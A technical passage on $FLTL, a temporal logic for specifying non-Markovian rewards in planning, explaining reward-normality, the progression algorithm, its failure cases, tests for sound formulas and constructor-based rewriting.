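The condition shows at once what is wrong with the bad formulas:

- For **○p → $**, let Γ be the sequence that stays in s0 for ever and let B be empty. The formula is true, because p is false at stage 1. But ⟨s0⟩ is in B_f and not in B, so "needed" fails.
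- For **□(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $)**, B_f is empty, so every B contains all of it. But relative to the empty behaviour the formula is false of the alternating sequence, so "enough" fails.
- For **$ ∨ ○$**, B_f is empty too, and the formula is false of every sequence relative to the empty behaviour, so "enough" fails again.

The formula ¬p U (p ∧ $), which rewards the first time p is true, satisfies the condition. If p is first true at stage m of Γ, both sides of the condition hold exactly when Γ(m) is in B. If p is never true on Γ, both sides hold whatever B is.

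| Formula | Histories in B_f | Reward-stable? | Reward-determinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○p → $ | all one-state histories | no | yes |
| □(○p → $) | all histories | no | yes |
| □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $) | none | yes | no |
| $ ∨ ○$ | none | yes | no |
| (○p → $) ∧ ○○($ ∨ ○$) | all one-state histories | no | no |
| ¬p U (p ∧ $) | those that end with the first p | yes | yes |

The table also shows that B_f alone isn't enough to tell whether a formula is sound. The set of all one-state histories, for example, is a sensible behaviour, and $ represents it properly. The formula ○p → $ has the same B_f as $. Two reward-normal formulas with the same B_f are always logically equivalent, because the definition gives them the same truth condition. But ○p → $ and $ are not equivalent, because without any rewards ○p → $ is true of some sequences and $ is true of none.

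Thiébaux and colleagues extend reward-normality to collections of formulas with numbers attached by requiring every formula in the collection to be reward-normal. They say that all the patterns they list for everyday use are reward-normal, but allow that abnormal formulas "may be interesting" for other purposes.

### Looking ahead without paying early

It would be natural to blame the next operator for instability and to ban it to the left of an arrow. That would be too strict. The 2006 paper uses the formula

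□((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○$)

for a process in which the agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two stages earlier. At the stage where p is true, the formula refers to a state that the agent has not yet reached. But the payment looks just as far ahead. By the time it is due, the history contains both p and q, and whatever happens later is irrelevant. B_f consists of the histories that have p true two stages before the end and q true at the end. On any sequence, the formula is true relative to B exactly when B contains those of its histories that fit this description, so the formula is reward-normal.

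Whether a formula settles when reward is due can depend on the number of next operators in front of $. Suppose p is true at stages 0 and 3, and q is true only at stage 2. Then p at stage 0 is followed by q two stages later, but p at stage 3 is not.

| Formula | Histories in B_f | Stages rewarded | Reward-normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □((p ∧ ○○q) → $) | p at the end | 0, 3 | no |
| □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○$) | p one stage before the end | 1, 4 | no |
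| □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○$) | p two stages before the end, q at the end | 2 | yes |
| □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○○$) | p three stages before the end, q one stage before the end | 3 | yes |

In the first two rows, q has no influence on the reward. The reward comes before q could be known, and since q might follow, B_f includes the reward every time. An agent that can bring about p but finds q difficult would ignore q. In the last row, the reward comes a stage later than necessary, which reduces its discounted value but does not make it ambiguous. A reward is safe if it comes no earlier than the last fact it depends on, so the obvious way to repair a formula that gives its reward too early is to postpone the reward.

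There is no limit to how far $ can be from that last fact. At stage 0, ¬p U (p ∧ $) refers to an event that may be a million stages away or may never happen, but $ is at the same stage as p. Counting next operators can also make a reward-normal formula look unstable. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that ○○⊤ → $ has the same shape as an unstable formula, with $ now and a condition two stages ahead. Since ⊤ is always true, the formula is equivalent to $ and is reward-normal.

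According to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), on checking a system's behaviour while it runs, a monitor can summarise the past in finitely many values at the current position, whereas future operators may leave several obligations to check later. The remark concerns formulas with time intervals, but the ordinary next operator has a similar effect. If p is true at stages 0 and 1, the formula □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○$) leaves open, at the end of stage 1, whether q holds at stage 2 and whether it holds at stage 3. Such open questions are harmless as long as each is answered by the time the reward that depends on it is due.

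Another way to make future operators safe is to apply them only to the history so far. Brafman and colleagues do this with a logic on finite sequences that has no reward constant, and Olivieri and colleagues use a related logic in the same way. A formula is true or false at the end of each history, as in the past-tense logic PLTL. Such a logic can even include "eventually". For example, Brafman and colleagues give the property that the robot will eventually serve every request for coffee. In the eight-stage example, with requests at stages 2, 3 and 5, this is true at stages 0 and 1, when nobody has asked yet. It is false at stages 2 and 3, while people are waiting, and true again from stage 4 onward, since the request at stage 5 is served at that same stage.

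The problem of early reward predates reward formulas and also arises outside them. In both papers, Thiébaux and colleagues describe it as inherent in linear-time formalisms wherever the present must not depend on the future. These formalisms evaluate a formula on a complete sequence of states, in which stage 6 is as much a given as stage 5, so a formula can link the two in either direction. The papers give two examples from research on reasoning about actions. One is the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold at which times from the events that start and end them, and the other is the use of temporal logic to describe actions and their effects.

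Many sequences of events satisfy the rule "if it rains at the next stage, the umbrella is open now", including those in which somebody happens to open an umbrella just before each shower. But a person who has to decide stage by stage, without a forecast, can be certain of obeying the rule only by keeping the umbrella open all the time. For the same reason, □(○p → $) rewards every history.

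## How is the reward worked out as states arrive?

To find B_f directly from its definition, a program would have to examine every behaviour on every infinite sequence of states. A planner that searches forward from s0 has only the formula and the states it has reached so far. Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney therefore use progression, which uses the current state to rewrite a formula into the one that must hold from the next state on. They adapted it from a method for checking whether a sequence of states satisfies an ordinary future-tense formula.

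### The rewriting rules

Progression takes a formula f, the current state s and a Boolean flag b, which is true if the present history is rewarded. It returns a new formula, Prog(b, s, f).

| Formula | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| $ | ⊤ if b is true, ⊥ if b is false |
| ⊤ or ⊥ | itself |
| p | ⊤ if p is true in s, otherwise ⊥ |
| ¬p | ⊤ if p is false in s, otherwise ⊥ |
| f ∧ g | Prog(b, s, f) ∧ Prog(b, s, g) |
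| f ∨ g | Prog(b, s, f) ∨ Prog(b, s, g) |
| ○f | f |
| f U g | Prog(b, s, g) ∨ (Prog(b, s, f) ∧ (f U g)) |

The program then simplifies expressions that contain the constants ⊤ and ⊥. For example, ⊤ ∧ f becomes f, ⊥ ∧ f becomes ⊥, ⊤ ∨ f becomes ⊤, and ⊥ ∨ f becomes f.

The rules evaluate everything that depends on the current state and postpone the rest. The formula ○f becomes f because the next stage is about to become the current one. The rule for U comes from the equivalence between f U g and g ∨ (f ∧ ○(f U g)). Since □f is short for f U ⊥, □f becomes Prog(b, s, f) ∧ □f.

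Rewriting preserves the formula's truth value. If b correctly records whether the history Γ(i) is in the behaviour B, then f is true at stage i relative to B exactly when Prog(b, Γi, f) is true at stage i + 1. Thiébaux and colleagues prove this by checking the rules one at a time.

Without $, the flag has no effect and these are the ordinary rules of progression, which are also used to monitor running systems. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) applies them to requirements such as a car's seat-belt rule. If the requirement turns into ⊥, the events so far have violated it and no later event can repair the violation. In $FLTL, the violation can be repaired, but only by giving a reward.

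### Assuming no reward, then checking

The rules take b as given, but the planner has to work it out. The algorithm of Thiébaux and colleagues first progresses the formula with b false. If the result is not ⊥, the algorithm gives no reward and keeps the result for the next stage. If the result is ⊥, the formula cannot be true without a reward now, so the algorithm gives one and progresses the original formula again with b true.

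Let F be ¬p U (p ∧ $), the formula for rewarding the first time p is true. In a state where p is false, the first pass turns p ∧ $ into ⊥ and ¬p into ⊤. The result, ⊥ ∨ (⊤ ∧ F), simplifies to F, so no reward is due and the formula stays the same. In a state where p is true, the first pass turns both p ∧ $ and ¬p into ⊥, so the whole formula becomes ⊥ and a reward is due. The second pass then turns p ∧ $ into ⊤, so the whole formula becomes ⊤.

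Here is the algorithm on the sequence s0, s0, s1, s0, s1, where p is true only in s1:

| Stage | State | Formula on arrival | First pass ($ false) | Reward | Formula for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s0 | F | F | no | F |
| 1 | s0 | F | F | no | F |
| 2 | s1 | F | ⊥ | yes | ⊤ (second pass) |
| 3 | s0 | ⊤ | ⊤ | no | ⊤ |
| 4 | s1 | ⊤ | ⊤ | no | ⊤ |

After stage 2 the formula is ⊤, which can never turn into ⊥, so the second visit to s1 earns nothing.

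Gretton, Price and Thiébaux (2003), in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, suggest reading a formula as "a recipe for distributing rewards", starting from the current state. Progression crosses off finished steps and adds those that have become relevant. Each pass takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

The response formula □(c → ○F) shows steps being added. Call it R. It rewards the first delivery (p) after each request (c). In the eight-stage coffee example it goes like this:

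| Stage | Event | Formula on arrival | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | R | no |
| 1 | delivery | R | no |
| 2 | request | R | no |
| 3 | request | R ∧ F | no |
| 4 | delivery | R ∧ F | yes |
| 5 | delivery and request | R | no |
| 6 | – | R ∧ F | no |
| 7 | delivery | R ∧ F | yes |

A request adds F, which means "the next delivery earns a reward", and a delivery removes it. The second request adds another F, so the formula at stage 4 is R ∧ F ∧ F, and a simplifier has to detect the duplicate. Bauer and Falcone mention that formulas can grow this way as events accumulate, but that a few practical simplification rules usually prevent it.

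Reinforcement learning also uses progression, but with a different signal for reward. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, LTL2Action, that gives a reward of 1 when the task formula becomes ⊤. This works only for tasks that can be finished. If the task is to reach a red zone infinitely often, a visit leaves the formula unchanged, so the formula alone cannot show progress. Abate and colleagues add a second formula that resets after every visit and sends a signal each time. The $FLTL formula □(p → $) doesn't change after a delivery either, but the reward depends on the result of the first pass, so every delivery is still rewarded.

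### Why the computed rewards are right

The correctness theorem in both papers applies when f is reward-normal, meaning that it requires only a reward at the end of each history in B_f, and never progresses to ⊥ on the sequence Γ. Under these conditions, the algorithm gives a reward at stage i exactly when Γ(i) is in B_f. The second condition refers to the formula the algorithm keeps for the next stage, not to the result of the first pass, which is ⊥ whenever a reward is due.

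The proof relies on the fact that if f is false of Γ under some allocation of rewards, then progressing f with that allocation's flags eventually produces ⊥. This would fail if the language had "eventually", since the rules could postpone an "eventually" formula that never comes true for ever without producing ⊥. In $FLTL, a finite stretch of the sequence is always enough to show that a formula is false, and by the end of that stretch the rules have used all the relevant states. Thiébaux and colleagues prove the fact by induction on the structure of the formula. If f ∨ g is false, for example, then f and g are both false, so both eventually become ⊥. When the first one does, only the other remains, until it becomes ⊥ too.

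Now let B be the set of histories for which the algorithm gives a reward.

- **The algorithm misses no reward.** The formula never became ⊥, so f is true of Γ relative to B. Since f is reward-normal, B must contain every history of Γ that is in B_f.
- **The algorithm gives no unnecessary reward.** Suppose it gives one at stage i. The first pass produced ⊥, so f is false relative to B without Γ(i), whatever happens later. Since f is reward-normal, this smaller set must lack some history of Γ that is in B_f. But B lacks none, so the missing history is Γ(i) itself.

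The theorem extends directly to a collection of formulas, each with its own number. The algorithm progresses each formula separately and adds up the numbers of those that bring reward at the current stage.

The second condition covers the whole sequence, including future stages. If a formula becomes ⊥ at stage 9, the algorithm may have missed a reward at stage 3, when there was no sign of a problem.

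### Formulas as memory

After the algorithm progresses a formula through a state, it no longer needs that state. The rewritten formula contains everything about the past that can affect later rewards, so it can serve as the extra information in an expanded state.

In the translation by Thiébaux and colleagues, an expanded state is a pair ⟨s, φ⟩, where s is a state of the original process and φ is the reward specification that applies on arrival at s. The first expanded state is ⟨s0, φ0⟩, where φ0 is the specification as the modeller wrote it. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability Pr(s, a, s′), then it leads from ⟨s, φ⟩ to ⟨s′, φ′⟩ with the same probability, where φ′ is φ progressed through s. The reward in ⟨s, φ⟩ is the sum of the numbers attached to the formulas that require a reward in s.

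For the two-state process with F : 1, this gives the four expanded states that the first section built by hand:

| Expanded state | Was p true earlier? | Reward | Formula passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨s0, F⟩ | no | 0 | F |
| ⟨s1, F⟩ | no | 1 | ⊤ |
| ⟨s0, ⊤⟩ | yes | 0 | ⊤ |
| ⟨s1, ⊤⟩ | yes | 0 | ⊤ |

The search starts in ⟨s0, F⟩, and the actions lead between expanded states as before. The labels F and ⊤ replace "no" and "yes", but nobody had to work out beforehand that one bit was enough. The label also changes at the right time automatically. On the first visit to s1 it is still F, because the algorithm has not yet progressed the formula through s1.

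Expanded states with different labels can be the same. In Thiébaux and colleagues' definition, two expanded states are the same if they have the same original state and the same immediate reward, and if progressing their specifications through that state gives equivalent results. In the coin example, the agent receives 5 for the first heads and 1 for each run of heads, heads, tails. Let h stand for heads and G for the second formula, □((h ∧ ○h ∧ ○○¬h) → ○○$). After one heads, G becomes G ∧ A, where A is h → ○(¬h → $). After two heads in a row, it becomes G ∧ A ∧ C, where C is ¬h → $. If the next toss is tails, C requires a reward and the formula returns to G.

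Together with the formula for the first heads, this gives four possible labels, and so eight pairs of coin side and label. Two of these pairs are tails with the label G and tails with the label G ∧ A, both after the first heads. Neither brings reward and both pass on G, so they are the same expanded state. The second and third heads in a row are the same state for a similar reason, which leaves six expanded states. The NMRDPP planning program makes such merging easier by labelling each expanded state with the specification it passes on, not the one in force on arrival.

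Progression can also guide the search. The modeller can add a formula without $ that every promising course of action should satisfy, such as □(p → ○q), "always follow p with q". The planner progresses this formula alongside the rewards and abandons any path on which it becomes ⊥. Thiébaux and colleagues took this idea, too, from TLPlan.

### When a formula collapses

If a reward formula becomes ⊥ even when the current state is rewarded, the algorithm raises an exception, stops, and shows the user the sequence of states that caused the problem. This happens because either an earlier reward is missing or the formula requires something that rewards cannot bring about.

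The formula ○p → $, officially written ○¬p ∨ $, is an example of an unstable formula. At stage 0 the first pass turns it into ¬p ∨ ⊥, which simplifies to ¬p. Because this is not ⊥, the algorithm gives no reward and keeps ¬p for stage 1. If p is false at stage 1, the formula becomes ⊤ and nothing more happens. If p is true, the formula becomes ⊥ in both passes and the algorithm raises an exception. It is then too late to give the reward, which was due at stage 0.

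Suppose the reward is 10 and p follows with probability 0.3. The formula's apparent meaning, its official meaning and the algorithm lead to three different payments:

| | If p follows (30%) | If p does not follow (70%) | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B_f | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Progression | 0, then an exception | 0 | 0 |

The zero for progression assumes that the exception stops the run before any reward is given. As written, the algorithm gives a reward when the first pass returns ⊥, so a program that ignored the exception would give 10 at stage 1, and again at every later stage because ⊥ always progresses to ⊥. With a discount factor of 0.9, these rewards are worth 90 in the runs where p follows, or 27 on average over all runs.

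The result is even worse for another unstable formula, $ U ○p, which is meant to reward every stage until p is about to become true. At stage 0 the first pass gives p ∨ (⊥ ∧ ($ U ○p)), which simplifies to p, so the algorithm gives no reward and requires p to be true at stage 1. If p first becomes true after stage 1, the run ends with an exception at stage 1 and the agent has received no reward.

Formulas that put conditions on the world can also raise the exception. The example task in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) is to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. Its last part is ¬lava U door. Writing this as the reward formula ¬lava U (door ∧ $) would be a mistake, because the formula becomes ⊥ with or without a reward if the agent steps into the lava before it reaches the door. In the original task, ⊥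 means that the agent has failed, but in $FLTL it means that the formula is wrong, since a reward formula should allow for failure. The formula ¬door U (lava ∨ (door ∧ $)) allows for it. This formula rewards the agent for reaching the door if it has avoided the lava, and becomes ⊤ if it has not.

### Failures without a warning

An exception occurs only if the planner reaches the states that cause it. With ○p → $, an agent that acts without planning ahead has a 70% chance of missing the problem. A planner that constructs every possible successor of the first state will always find it, however unlikely p is. But planners that stop early or ignore unpromising actions leave much of the process unexplored, so producing a plan without an exception doesn't prove that the formula was sound.

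Some formulas, such as □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $), never raise an exception on any sequence. This formula leaves open whether to reward p or ¬p. If p is false at stage 0, the right half becomes ⊥ in the first pass because it requires a reward now. The left half requires nothing at this stage, so the formula becomes □(p → $). If p is true at stage 0, the algorithm keeps □(¬p → $) instead. Either way, the remaining formula is sound and can never raise an exception.

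So the algorithm rewards whichever condition did not hold in the first state. This is one way to satisfy the formula, but the modeller wrote nothing to select it over the others, and B_f contains no histories. The two-state process starts in s0, where p is false, so the agent receives rewards in s1. If the process started in s1, the agent would receive rewards in s0. Changing the start state would reverse the agent's goal, and the program would not report an error.

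The formula $ ∨ ○$, which requires a reward at stage 0 or stage 1, is another exception. The first pass at stage 0 gives ⊥ ∨ $, or just $, so the algorithm gives no reward then and has to give one at stage 1. In general it postpones an optional reward until the last possible moment, so $ ∨ ○$ ∨ ○○$ brings a reward at stage 2. B_f, by contrast, is again empty. Gretton says the algorithm allocates the reward for $ ∨ ○$ "arguably incorrectly", whereas for ○p → $ it is "simply wrong".

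### A sound formula that loses its reward

The algorithm can also fail on a formula such as ○○⊤ → $, which is reward-normal because it is equivalent to $.

In its official form the formula is ○○⊥ ∨ $, and the first pass at stage 0 turns it into ○⊥. This can never be true, because it requires ⊥ to hold at the next stage. But the algorithm checks only for the symbol ⊥ itself, so it gives no reward, and at stage 1 the formula becomes ⊥ and raises an exception. The plain formula $ becomes ⊥ in the first pass, and the algorithm rewards it correctly. Two equivalent formulas can therefore lead to different rewards.

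Monitoring has the same limitation. A formula that has become neither ⊤ nor ⊥ may still be violated by every continuation, as ○⊥ is. Bauer and Falcone state that some continuations will satisfy such a formula and others will violate it, which is true of most formulas but not all.

A rule that simplifies ○⊥ to ⊥ would fix this example, but not ○(p ∨ ¬p) → $, which is also equivalent to $. The first pass on that formula leaves p ∧ ¬p, so the simplifier would also have to recognise contradictions. A complete test for reward-normal formulas replaces any $ left after the first pass with ⊤ and checks whether any sequence of states satisfies the result. If none does, a reward is due now. The test works because withholding a reward makes a reward-normal formula false on every continuation exactly when that reward is required. But it requires theorem proving at every new state, and in practice Thiébaux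 and colleagues use fast simplification instead.

The other remedy they consider is backtracking. When a formula becomes ⊥, the algorithm could return to an earlier stage, change the flag from false to true and progress the formula again. For ○○⊤ → $, going back one stage would be enough. They say that the algorithm would need backtracking to be correct for all reward-normal formulas, but that they decided against it for efficiency.

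Progression needs only the current state, the current formula and one flag, which is why a formula can replace the history in an expanded state. Backtracking to change earlier rewards would take a lot of memory and computation. The planner would have to keep the old states and formulas, and revise the values of policies that it had already calculated from the earlier rewards. After ten stages there are 1,024 possible combinations of flags, though the search would rarely need to try them all.

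So the responsibility falls on the person who writes the formula. Thiébaux and colleagues expect "commonsense precautions" to be enough in all routine cases, such as not making rewards depend explicitly on future-tense expressions. This advice rules out ○p → $, $ U ○p and ○○⊤ → $, all of which can raise an exception. It is less helpful with $ ∨ ○$ and □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $), where the reward does not depend on any future event and the algorithm gives no warning.

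## How can a formula be checked before it is used?

Progression can allocate the wrong rewards without raising an exception, so it is safest to find a bad formula before planning starts. Slaney showed that a program can always detect one by building and comparing automata, which are machines with finitely many internal modes that read a sequence one state at a time. Thiébaux and colleagues note that this procedure always terminates but call it "rather intricate in practice". They therefore also offer a simpler alternative, four operations that always turn reward-normal formulas into reward-normal formulas.

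### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a formula is reward-normal is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula without $ is valid, meaning true of every sequence. A formula without $ is reward-normal exactly when it is valid, because a reward cannot make it true where it is false. Thiébaux and colleagues conclude that we should not expect a simple syntactic criterion for reward-normality.

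Validity is hard to decide even in a logic without "eventually". *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2022) studies a fragment that matches $FLTL without its $. (It has an operator called "release" where $FLTL has weak until, but each can define the other.) Over infinite sequences, validity is PSPACE-complete both in this fragment and in the full logic, even though a finite stretch of a sequence is enough to show that a formula in the fragment is false. A program can decide validity with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finishes in polynomial time.

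The until operator causes this. Markey (2004), in *Past is for Free*, considers formulas that contain only "always" and "next", with negation restricted as in $FLTL. Checking their validity is coNP-complete, which means that every invalid formula has a short counterexample that a program can check quickly. (One theorem in Artale and colleagues lists this case as PSPACE-complete, but their table of results lists it as coNP-complete, as Markey does.) Many reward formulas, such as □((p ∧ ○○q) → ○○$), use only these two operators. Deciding whether such a formula is true of at least one sequence is still PSPACE-complete.

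These results are lower bounds on how the computation needed to check reward-normality grows with formula length. Handwritten formulas usually have a dozen or two symbols, so the worst case may never matter.

### Withholding one reward at a time

A test for reward-normality follows from the definition. Extra rewards never make a true formula false, so if a formula is false when every stage except one is rewarded, it can be true only if that stage is rewarded too.

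Let C be the set of histories w with the following property: some infinite sequence begins with w, and f is false of that sequence when every stage brings reward except the end of w. Then:

**f is reward-normal exactly when f is equivalent to "reward arrives at the end of every history in C".**

"Equivalent" means that the two have the same truth value for every sequence and every behaviour. The proof has two directions.

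- **Suppose f is reward-normal.** Then f is false of a sequence exactly when some history in B_f on that sequence brings no reward. If the end of w is the only stage without reward, f is false exactly when w is in B_f. So C is the same set as B_f, and f requires only a reward at the end of every history in it.
- **Suppose f is equivalent to "reward arrives at the end of every history in C".** A behaviour makes this true of every sequence exactly when it contains all of C. The intersection of these behaviours is C itself, so B_f = C. The assumed equivalence is then the definition of reward-normality.

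The formula ○p → $ is false only if there is no reward at stage 0 and p is true at stage 1. Withholding the reward at stage 0 can therefore make the formula false, but withholding any other single reward cannot, so C is the set of all one-state histories. The formula $ states that reward arrives at the end of every one-state history. It is not equivalent to ○p → $, so ○p → $ fails the test.

The formula □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $) still holds when a single reward is missing. If p is true at that stage, the right half holds, and if p is false, the left half does. C is therefore empty, so "reward arrives at the end of every history in C" is always true. But the formula is false when p alternates between true and false and no rewards are given, so it fails the check too.

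Withholding a reward at a given stage makes □(p → $) false exactly when p is true at that stage. C is the set of histories that end in a state where p is true. The formula requires only a reward at the end of each of these histories, so it passes the check.

| Formula | C | Where f and the requirement on C disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○p → $ | all one-state histories | p false at stage 1, no rewards: f is true | unstable |
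| □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $) | none | p alternates, no rewards: f is false | indeterminate |
| p ∧ $ | ⟨s1⟩ and all histories that start in s0 | p false at stage 0, all stages rewarded: f is false | indeterminate |
| □(p → $) | histories that end with p | nowhere | reward-normal |
| ○○⊤ → $ | all one-state histories | nowhere | reward-normal |

The kind of disagreement shows what is wrong with f. If f can be true while a history in C goes unrewarded, then f requires a reward for that history on some continuations but not on others, so f is reward-unstable. If f can be false even though every history in C is rewarded, then the required rewards are not enough to make f true, so f is reward-indeterminate. In both cases, the modeller gets a concrete sequence to examine.

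### Carrying out the test by program

The definition of C involves infinitely many histories and behaviours, but a program can work with a finite graph. Each stage of a sequence has a different history, so every pattern of rewards along the sequence comes from some behaviour. The program can therefore treat $ as an ordinary proposition that may be true or false at any stage.

Progression supplies the graph. Starting from f, the program rewrites the formula through every possible state, once with a reward and once without, and does the same for each new formula it obtains. For F, the formula ¬p U (p ∧ $) that rewards the first time p is true, only three formulas turn up:

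| Formula | State | Next formula with reward | Next formula without reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | p false | F | F |
| F | p true | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| ⊤ | either | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| ⊥ | either | ⊥ | ⊥ |

To check whether a history is in C, the program follows it through the graph, giving a reward at every stage except the last. The history is in C if some further states then lead to ⊥ even with a reward at every later stage. For ⟨s0, s0, s1⟩, the formula stays F for two stages and becomes ⊥ when the last reward is withheld, so this history is in C. For ⟨s0, s1, s0⟩, the formula is already ⊤ when the reward is withheld, so this history is not in C.

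The program then follows two copies of the formula through the graph together. The first copy receives every reward and shows at each stage whether the current history is in C. The second receives whatever pattern of rewards the program is trying out. If the second copy reaches ⊥ even though every history in C has been rewarded, f is indeterminate. If it can avoid ⊥ forever even though some history in C has not been rewarded, f is unstable.

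"For ever" matters here because ○○⊤ → $ passes through ○⊥ before it reaches ⊥, so a program that stopped after one stage would wrongly call it unstable. Tools designed for finite sequences can make the same mistake, because they may accept ○⊥ as true at the last state. Artale and colleagues show that, on finite sequences, any formula of this kind that is true of some sequence is true of one with a single state.

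The graph is always finite, because every rewritten formula combines parts of the original using "and" and "or", but it can be enormous. A formula with n parts allows up to 2^(2ⁿ) combinations with different meanings, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. The program also has to merge formulas that mean the same thing, such as F and F ∧ F.

There is an easier version for a modeller who can describe the intended behaviour in the past tense. The second half of the proof works for any set of histories, not only for C, so it is enough to show that f is equivalent to □(g → $), where g is a past-tense formula for the intended histories. For the first time p is true, this means comparing ¬p U (p ∧ $) with

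□((p ∧ ¬⊖(⊤ S p)) → $)

If the answer is yes, the formula is reward-normal and rewards the right histories. Existing software can do much of this check. An example script for Spot, a library for temporal logic and automata, translates a future-tense formula that contains past-tense parts into a single automaton. In Spot, U means strong until, so the modeller has to write $FLTL's weak until as W.

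### Four operations that preserve soundness

It takes less work to build the formula so that it needs no test. Thiébaux and colleagues define four operations for this, called constructors. In the table, f and g are reward-normal formulas, and m is a "material" formula, which contains neither $ nor any temporal operator and so depends only on the current state.

| Operation | Formula | Rewarded histories |
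|---|---|---|
| Delay | ○f | any one state, followed by a history in B_f |
| Condition | m → f | histories in B_f whose first state satisfies m |
| Loop | f U m | any number of states that fail m (possibly none), followed by a history in B_f whose first state also fails m |
| Union | f ∧ g | histories in B_f or in B_g |

Slaney proved that delay, condition, union and loop always yield reward-normal formulas. Delay only moves the required rewards one stage later. Condition cancels them if the first state does not satisfy m, which is known before any reward is due. Union requires two sets of rewards. Loop starts f again at every stage until m becomes true, so it amounts to a union of delayed copies of f. With m = ⊥ the copies never stop, so f U ⊥ is □f.

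The loop row needs care. In f U m, a copy of f starts at stage k if m has been false at every stage from 0 to k. Once the copy has started it runs to its end, even if m becomes true in the meantime. So only its first state has to fail m. The equation that Gretton prints for this case is stricter and requires every state of the copy to fail m. For $ U ¬p the difference is invisible, because a copy of $ lasts one state. But take ○(p → $) U p. Each copy starts at a stage where p is false and rewards p at the next stage, so the formula should reward the first p that comes after stage 0. Under the printed equation p would have to be false at that next stage too, and the formula would never bring a reward. (Gretton uses the equation to prove that these formulas cannot count, and the proof also works with the corrected one.)

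The restrictions on m are necessary. If m could contain ○p, condition would produce ○p → $ and loop would produce $ U ○p, both of which are unstable. If the right side of a loop could contain $, the result might not determine which stages bring reward. For example, $ U ○$ is true if only stage 1 brings reward, and also if only stages 0 and 2 do.

The simplest starting point is $, which rewards all one-state histories. Most of the formulas in earlier sections are already in constructor form. For example, □(p → $) is built from $ by adding the condition p and then a loop with ⊥. The formula □(c → ○□(p → $)), which rewards every delivery after the first request, adds a delay, the condition c and a second loop. The formula □(q → ($ U ¬p)), which rewards p having been true ever since q was, uses a condition and two loops.

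Constructor formulas also progress correctly, which reward-normality alone does not guarantee. In the first pass, a material formula becomes ⊤ or ⊥ because it depends only on the current state, while a delayed formula cannot become ⊥ until a later stage. The whole formula therefore becomes ⊥ exactly when a $ is due now. In the second pass that $ becomes ⊤, so the whole formula cannot become ⊥. A planner given a constructor formula never raises an exception, needs no theorem prover, and allocates exactly the rewards in B_f. Gretton restricts the whole language to these formulas because of this correspondence between progression and B_f.

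### Rewriting a formula into constructor form

Some reward-normal formulas do not have the required shape. In □((p ∧ ○q) → ○$), for instance, the condition contains a next operator, so it is not material. Thiébaux and colleagues replace it with

□(p → ○(q → $))

The two formulas are equivalent. Both require a reward at the next stage if p is true now and q is true then, but the second tests q when the agent reaches that stage. Repeating the same step handles longer patterns. For example, it turns the coin reward for heads, heads, tails from □((h ∧ ○h ∧ ○○¬h) → ○○$) into □(h → ○(h → ○(¬h → $))).

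This step correctly fails for ○p → $, where the condition on $ concerns the next stage. In a constructor formula, every condition on a $ concerns the stage of that $ or an earlier one.

The first time p is true takes more thought. The formula ¬p U (p ∧ $) has $ on the wrong side of U, and Thiébaux and colleagues offer this paraphrase:

(p → $) ∧ (○(p → $) U p)

The left half rewards p at stage 0. In the right half, each stage starts a copy of ○(p → $) as long as p has never been true, and that copy rewards p at the next stage. If p is first true at stage 3, copies start at stages 0, 1 and 2. The first two require nothing because p is false at stages 1 and 2, and the third requires a reward at stage 3. No copy starts at stage 3 or later, so later occurrences of p are not rewarded.

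Progression works the same way on the paraphrase as on the original. In a state where p is false, the left half becomes ⊤, and the right half becomes (p → $) ∧ (○(p → $) U p), which is the whole formula again. In a state where p is true, the first pass gives ⊥, so the agent receives its reward, and the second pass gives ⊤.

The same idea works for another pattern from the 2006 paper, ¬q U ((¬p ∧ ¬q) ∨ (q ∧ $)), which rewards the first q if p was true at every earlier stage. In constructor form it is

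(q → $) ∧ (○(q → $) U (q ∨ ¬p))

The loop now stops at the first q or at the first stage without p, whichever comes first. If it stopped only at q, it would reward the first q regardless of p.

Constructor formulas can also be combined in ways that the four operations do not provide directly. According to Thiébaux and colleagues, the behaviours they represent are closed under union, intersection and concatenation. Union is simply "and". For concatenation, where a history in B_f must come first and a history in B_g must follow it, replacing every $ in f with ○g is enough. Let f be the paraphrase for the first request c, and let g be the paraphrase for the first delivery p. The result is

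(c → ○g) ∧ (○(c → ○g) U c)

This formula rewards only the first delivery after the first request. In the eight-stage coffee example, where the first request comes at stage 2, the agent receives a single reward, at stage 4. The response formula □(c → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $))) also gives a reward at stage 7, because it starts again with every request.

### An order of work

A specification is reward-normal if each of its formulas is, so a modeller can check the formulas one at a time and ignore their reward values. It makes sense to begin with the checks that need the least computation.

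1. **Replace $ with ⊤ and check that the result is true of every sequence.** This finds formulas that demand something of the world, such as p ∧ $ or ¬lava U (door ∧ $). It misses ○p → $ and □(p → $) ∨ □(¬p → $), which both become true of every sequence.

2. **Rewrite the formula in constructor form.** If this works, the formula is reward-normal and progression will handle it correctly, provided that the rewriting has not changed its meaning. It can still be the wrong formula for the job. Somebody who wants to reward p once and writes □(p → □$) has a perfectly good constructor formula that brings a reward at every stage from the first p onward. A failed attempt proves nothing either, since some sound rewards, such as one for a strictly alternating history, have no constructor form.

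3. **Test the remaining formulas with C, or compare them with a past-tense description.** The test gives a definite answer about reward-normality, but it approves ○○⊤ → $, which makes the planner raise an exception. It also covers sequences that the available actions can never produce, so it may reject a formula whose faults would never show up in the process at hand.

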